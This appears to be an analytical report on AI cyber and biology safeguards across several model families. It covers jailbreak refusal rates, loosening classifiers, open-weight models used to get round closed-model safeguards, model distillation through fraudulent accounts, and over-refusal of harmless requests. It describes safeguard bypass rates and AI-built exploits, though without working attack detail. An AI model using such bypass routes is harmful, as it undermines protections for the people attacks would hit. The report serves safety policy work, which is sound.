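The difference between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on cyber jailbreaks is within the margin of error. In biology, Sol refused far fewer harmless requests than GPT-5.5 but was slightly less safe on severe requests. Astra made the opposite tradeoff, with unsafe responses to severe requests falling from 5.7% to 0.2% and wrongful refusals doubling from 1.1% to 2.2%. That seems worthwhile for a model this capable, though users who get the extra refusals may disagree.

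OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra's resistance to jailbreaks also improved on longer tasks, where AISI's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 had worked.

OpenAI applied some of its new safeguards to only part of the GPT-6 family. It rated GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna as High rather than Critical, and gave them the same safeguards as their GPT-5.6 counterparts. Both models still benefited from better training, and GPT-6 Sol refused 79.8% of the cyber jailbreaks.

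Loosening safeguards has gone more slowly. On 1 September, OpenAI planned to extend access for advanced cyber work to Daybreak Blue users, after starting with a small group of testers. Three months later, Astra still applied its standard safeguards to Blue users who lacked further approval.

### Anthropic's revisions after the launch of Fable 5

Anthropic started with stricter safeguards and has mostly loosened them. In its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, the company promised to reduce false positives as quickly as possible. It tightened the cyber classifier in June, then published its four categories of cyber activity in July and warned that they might change.

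Anthropic changed the biology safeguards first. On 7 August, 59 days after the launch, it released the retrained classifier, which reduced biology blocks by about 85%. People who wanted to understand their symptoms or laboratory results benefited most, and clinicians could use the model for more of their work. Researchers had to wait for the Life Sciences Verification Program, a separate way to get access to Mythos.

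Cyber interventions fell by 60% with Fable 5.1 in September, even though Anthropic had widened the safety margin because the new model was better at hacking. They fell because Anthropic had also begun to allow searches for vulnerabilities in source code and had made the classifier more accurate. Fable 5.1's safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those of the less capable Opus 5.

Anthropic's benchmark results show roughly how much the remaining safeguards reduce performance. Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding work, while Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, scored 60.9%. When the safeguards were triggered, a weaker model finished Fable's task. A loss of about five percentage points is noticeable on a test that isn't about attacks, but Fable 5.1 still did much better than Fable 5, which scored 42%.

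Fable 5.2, released in November, had about 55% fewer blocks overall than Fable 5.1. In biology, blocks fell by 85% and then by another 40%, which would leave about 9% of the number at launch, although Anthropic may have measured the two reductions differently. Anthropic also expanded both verification programmes, so some of the work that Fable still blocks can now be done through them.

### Loosening and retiring safeguards

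A developer has good reason to loosen a safeguard when a better classifier can distinguish requests that the old one confused, when the risky work can move to a trusted access programme, or when attackers can get the same capability from other tools.

Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities in Anthropic's test, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. These figures suggest that blocking Mythos-level models from finding ordinary flaws protects little. But a security firm told Anthropic that one in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos 5.2 found had been missed by every other leading model it tested. Under Anthropic's July policy, searching for those bugs would be high-risk, but nobody can tell beforehand which searches will find them.

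If Fable 5.2 keeps the permission that Fable 5.1 received in September, the public can now look for some of those bugs too. Anthropic justified the September change by the defensive value of finding flaws, and it still blocks exploit writing. That position is reasonable, but it differs from July's, and the comparison with other models isn't enough to support it.

Companies also risk circular reasoning. If one loosens a safeguard because a rival's model can do the same work, and the rival then loosens its own for the same reason, both can end up allowing something that neither would have allowed first. Comparing against what the public can get from the rival's model with its safeguards on would avoid part of this problem.

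A change that loosens a safeguard should pass the same tests as a repair: known bypasses, new variants, real traffic and a staged release. A drop in blocked requests is easy to measure and pleases customers, but a drop in the number of attacks caught is much harder to see, so the developer has to look for it deliberately.

Temporary rules need an expiry date. Nobody will notice one rule that wrongly blocks 0.01% of requests, but fifty such rules could block 0.5%, ten times the total refusal rate that Cunningham and colleagues achieved with their classifiers. To decide whether to keep a rule, a developer can check what it blocks that no other layer would. If the rule alone blocks 500 requests in a month and reviewers find nothing harmful among them, the true share of harmful requests among those it alone blocks is probably below 0.6%. The developer should then rerun the original bypass with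 the rule switched off. If the other layers stop it, the developer can remove the rule but should keep the bypass in the regression tests.

### A review calendar

The EU's code of practice requires companies to update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. Updating the safeguards themselves every six months would be too slow, since Anthropic changed Fable's safeguards four times in the five months after its launch. A developer could follow a calendar like the one below.

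| When | What to check | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Each release | Activation classifiers on the new model | No release until they match the old ones on stored attacks |
| Each release | All known bypasses, with severity scored again for the new model's abilities | Repair any that work, including those once rated harmless |
| Each release | Every new tool and product | New test cases for any new route to harm |
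| Each release | Blocks of harmless requests, by type of user | A date for reviewing any extra margin added for the launch |
| Each month | What rival models and public tools can now do | Move capabilities between categories, in either direction |
| Each month | Temporary rules | Replace, renew or remove each one |
| Each month | Median and longest times to notice and repair a bypass | More staff or a simpler approval process if they are rising |
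| After each incident | Stored conversations, for earlier use of the bypass | Action on the accounts and a corrected estimate of how long it was open |
| After each incident | New variants, by people who didn't build the repair | A broader repair if too many get through |
| After each incident | The developer's other models and products | The same repair wherever the method works |
| 30 days after each incident | The repair, with fresh variants and a month of false positives | Close the case or reopen it |

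The check after 30 days is the easiest to skip, because by then the people who built the repair will be working on something else. It is also the first check where the developer can judge the repair on a full month of real traffic.

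## What safeguards on one model can achieve when attackers can use another

An attacker who can't get help from one model can try another. The obvious alternatives are open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. By December 2026, the best of them was about as good at breaking into simulated company networks as Mythos 5, the restricted model that Anthropic released in June. Safeguards on closed models therefore prevent less harm than they would if closed models were the only capable ones.

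### Why a blocked attacker may switch models

A criminal group that wants an exploit for a water company's pump controllers could spend weeks trying to get past Fable's safeguards and lose accounts in the process, or it could use a somewhat weaker model that doesn't refuse.

The weaker model may also be cheaper. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July, puts the cost of one long attempt on a simulated network at about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The same attempt cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far.

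Running a large open model privately takes expensive hardware. The weights of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, fill 1.4 terabytes, according to the news site Forkast. An attacker who can afford the hardware can use the model without any provider seeing the requests. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe expects private AI agents to help criminals with many parts of their work. Attackers without the hardware can pay a hosting company to run the model.

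The earlier example had 1,000 attackers, of whom 5% would succeed unaided and 20% with an unprotected model. Safeguards made 90% of them give up on the model. Now suppose those who give up can use an open model instead, and 15% of those who use it would succeed.

| | No open model | With the open model |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, closed model unprotected | 200 | 200 |
| Successful attacks, closed model safeguarded | 65 | 155 |
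| Attacks that the safeguards prevent | 135 | 45 |

The safeguards turn away the same number of attackers in both columns and wrongly block the same number of defenders, but they prevent only a third as many attacks once the open model exists. If the open model were as good as the closed one, the safeguards would prevent no attacks.

### Open and stolen weights

Classifiers, monitoring and bans all operate on the developer's servers, so they don't apply to someone who downloads the weights. Refusal training comes with the weights, but further training can easily undo it. If someone finds a bypass, the developer can publish a repaired version but can't replace the copies people already have. Hosting companies can add their own classifiers, but attackers can choose a host that hasn't.

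Many open models have weak safeguards against misuse. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks set by the non-profit SaferAI. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that simple techniques bypassed the safeguards of Z.ai's next model between 64% and 100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but other testers have reported similar results for open models.

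Theft of a closed model's weights would have the same effect as publishing them, and it could be worse for defenders. When a company publishes weights, everyone knows what attackers now have, but a thief could use the most capable model in the world for months before anyone found out.

### How far behind open models are

Researchers estimate the gap between open and closed models by taking an open model's test score, finding the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as well, and measuring the time between the two releases.

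*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the lag with a general index of AI ability. The best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was level with Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days before Kimi's weights. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days, because it widens by a day each day until someone releases a better open model. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

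AISI and the research group Epoch AI have separately measured models' cyber ability. In July, AISI gave models 70 short tasks and a simulated company network that would take an expert about 20 hours to break through. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, adds three newer and better-protected networks. Epoch AI combines cyber tests into an index, and its *Open-weight models* includes an estimate from October.

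| Measurement | Open model | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, general ability, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
| AISI, short cyber tasks, July | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated network, July | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber index, October | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| AISI, newer networks, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months |

The last figure is the time between the release of Mythos 5 and the publication of Kimi's weights. The comparison between the two models is based on few runs. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that on one network Kimi completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, a difference that could easily be chance. Kimi did not refuse any requests, and each successful attack cost about $42. The networks had no human defenders.

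Neither model compromised the Zero Energy network, which GPT-6 Astra compromised in every completed run. If open models stay four to seven months behind closed ones, an open model should be able to compromise it between January and April 2027. Britain's NCSC also expects open models to match today's best closed models in 2027.

How far a model trails in general capability can be a poor guide to how far it trails on cyber tasks. Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind on Raschka's index when its weights came out, but it scored 32.2% on exploit tasks in a British and American government test, compared with an average of 76.2% for top US models (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). GLM-5.2 showed the opposite pattern, as CAISI found it similar to a December model overall but to a newer February model on cyber tasks.

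The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. An analysis of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, put open models 4–6 months behind on public tests and 8–10 months behind on private ones. Developers can tune a model to public tests, even unintentionally, so measuring the gap on those tests alone may underestimate it.

### What an open-weight developer can do before release

Moonshot tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro worse at hacking after noticing that the model's ability to exploit flaws rose steadily during later training, although nobody had set out to teach it. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company traced this rise to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its results. Moonshot removed both from the public version's training and kept the ordinary coding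 tasks.

It then tested both versions on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. Each version got the source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control of the program. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |
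| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

Removing the material doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but left most of the improvement over K3. If all the tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent, an attacker could make up the difference with one or two more attempts per task. The released model may be unable to do some tasks at all, so this estimate probably understates the benefit of removing the material.

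Moonshot aimed only to avoid extending what the most capable models can do, and its model scored below an open rival on this test. Publishing the comparison was useful, and other developers should do the same. But the same filtered model matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests, so the filtering didn't make it safe.

Z.ai took a different approach with GLM-5.3, which it had deliberately trained to find vulnerabilities. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company delayed publishing the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, and gave selected security partners early access. Two weeks is enough to fix some urgent flaws in a few products, but far too short for most organizations to examine their software. The bypass rates that Fasano and colleagues found suggest that the added safeguards achieved little.

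Data filtering looks more promising in biology. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after removing text related to biological threats. The filtering caused no visible loss of other abilities, and up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text did not restore the missing knowledge. Earlier safeguards added after the main training had mostly failed within a few dozen steps. However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, and they were far smaller than Kimi K3.1 Pro.

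The difference between the two fields makes sense because a model can be a good general assistant without knowing how to handle a particular pathogen. Exploiting software, however, mostly takes the skills of a good programmer, such as reading unfamiliar code, working out why a program crashed and trying again. Removing those skills would ruin the model for coding, which is what most customers want it for.

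### Copying a model through its answers

A developer can also narrow the gap through distillation, which doesn't require access to a rival's weights. The developer sends the rival's model a huge number of questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. Companies often distill their own models, but the leading developers forbid competitors to distill theirs.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages under 700 exchanges per account, which wouldn't stand out if spread over a month. Later the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on answers from Fable.

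A classifier that detects harmful requests does little to prevent copying, because the copier mostly wants good answers to harmless questions. Developers have to look for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment details or thousands of similar prompts designed to cover a whole subject. They can make accounts harder to open, hide the model's detailed reasoning, which is especially useful for training a copy, and warn each other about suspicious networks. Anthropic's September change also blocked one common method of copying. These measures make copying slower and more expensive, but a developer that sells millions of answers can't stop it completely.

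Cyber safeguards may still limit what a developer gains by copying a model. If Fable refuses to write exploits, its answers contain few exploits to learn from. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* notes that K3's weak cyber results fit the allegation against Moonshot. The results could also be weak because Moonshot hadn't trained K3 much on security. In either case, any protection was brief, because K3.1 Pro, the same base model with more training, caught up with Mythos 5 within months.

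### Burdening defenders or buying time

Some people conclude that strict safeguards on closed models mostly burden defenders. A column in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and recommends that governments concentrate on better security. On this view, an attacker whom Fable blocks can use GLM-5.3, while a company's security team may be unable to use a Chinese model or may lack the staff to run one.

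The opposing view is that a delay of several months is valuable if defenders use it. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, got early access to Mythos Preview. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities the model had found. An earlier effort with Opus 4.6 had led to 22 fixes. Counting bugs found by any means, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. An attacker who gets a similar model in the autumn won't find those flaws in an updated browser.

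But Firefox also shows the limits of a head start. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 the fixes that Mozilla had published in its source code but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working attacks on all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 each. A user only had to visit a web page for the attacker to read files on their computer. None of the companies hosting the model blocked the work.

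The attacks on the latest versions also needed another flaw that nobody had reported, so months of scanning with stronger models had missed at least one. Mozilla fixed the flaw after Ament and colleagues reported it. They also spent about $100,000 on similar attacks on Chrome, without success. They warn against concluding much from this, because better prompts or a stronger open model might succeed.

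Finding flaws early helps only if the fixes reach users quickly. Firefox and Chrome now update weekly, which is still longer than the two days GLM-5.3 needed. A water company that updates its pump controllers once a year is much worse off. Incident responders are another bottleneck. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of critical disclosures in October that strained them, though Lambert takes the strain as a sign that the system is working.

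Both conclusions can be right about different capabilities. Blocking work that GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro already does well protects little, but blocking work that only Astra can do may delay attackers by several months. That delay is wasted if the defenders who need the capability can't get it either. Strict public safeguards are therefore much easier to justify alongside a large trusted access programme than a small one.

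### Evidence that would help to decide

The most direct test of defenders' head start would begin on the day a strong open model appears. Researchers would run it on programs that defenders had already examined with a restricted model, and on similar programs that they hadn't. If it could exploit 10% of the examined programs and 40% of the others, the head start would have cut the share of programs it could exploit by three quarters. If the figures were 38% and 40%, the head start would have achieved almost nothing. Organizations that get early access probably have better security anyway, so a fair test would require choosing at random which applicants on a waiting list get access first.

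Investigators could also record which model attackers used in each serious intrusion and whether they had tried a safeguarded one first. If most blocked attackers finish the same job with an open model within days, the safeguards are preventing little. The gap between the models still matters if many blocked attackers give up or do noticeably worse.

Developers could also survey the defenders they block to learn how many abandon the work, which is a much greater loss than taking ten minutes to get the same answer from another model. Nobody has published figures on how often either happens.
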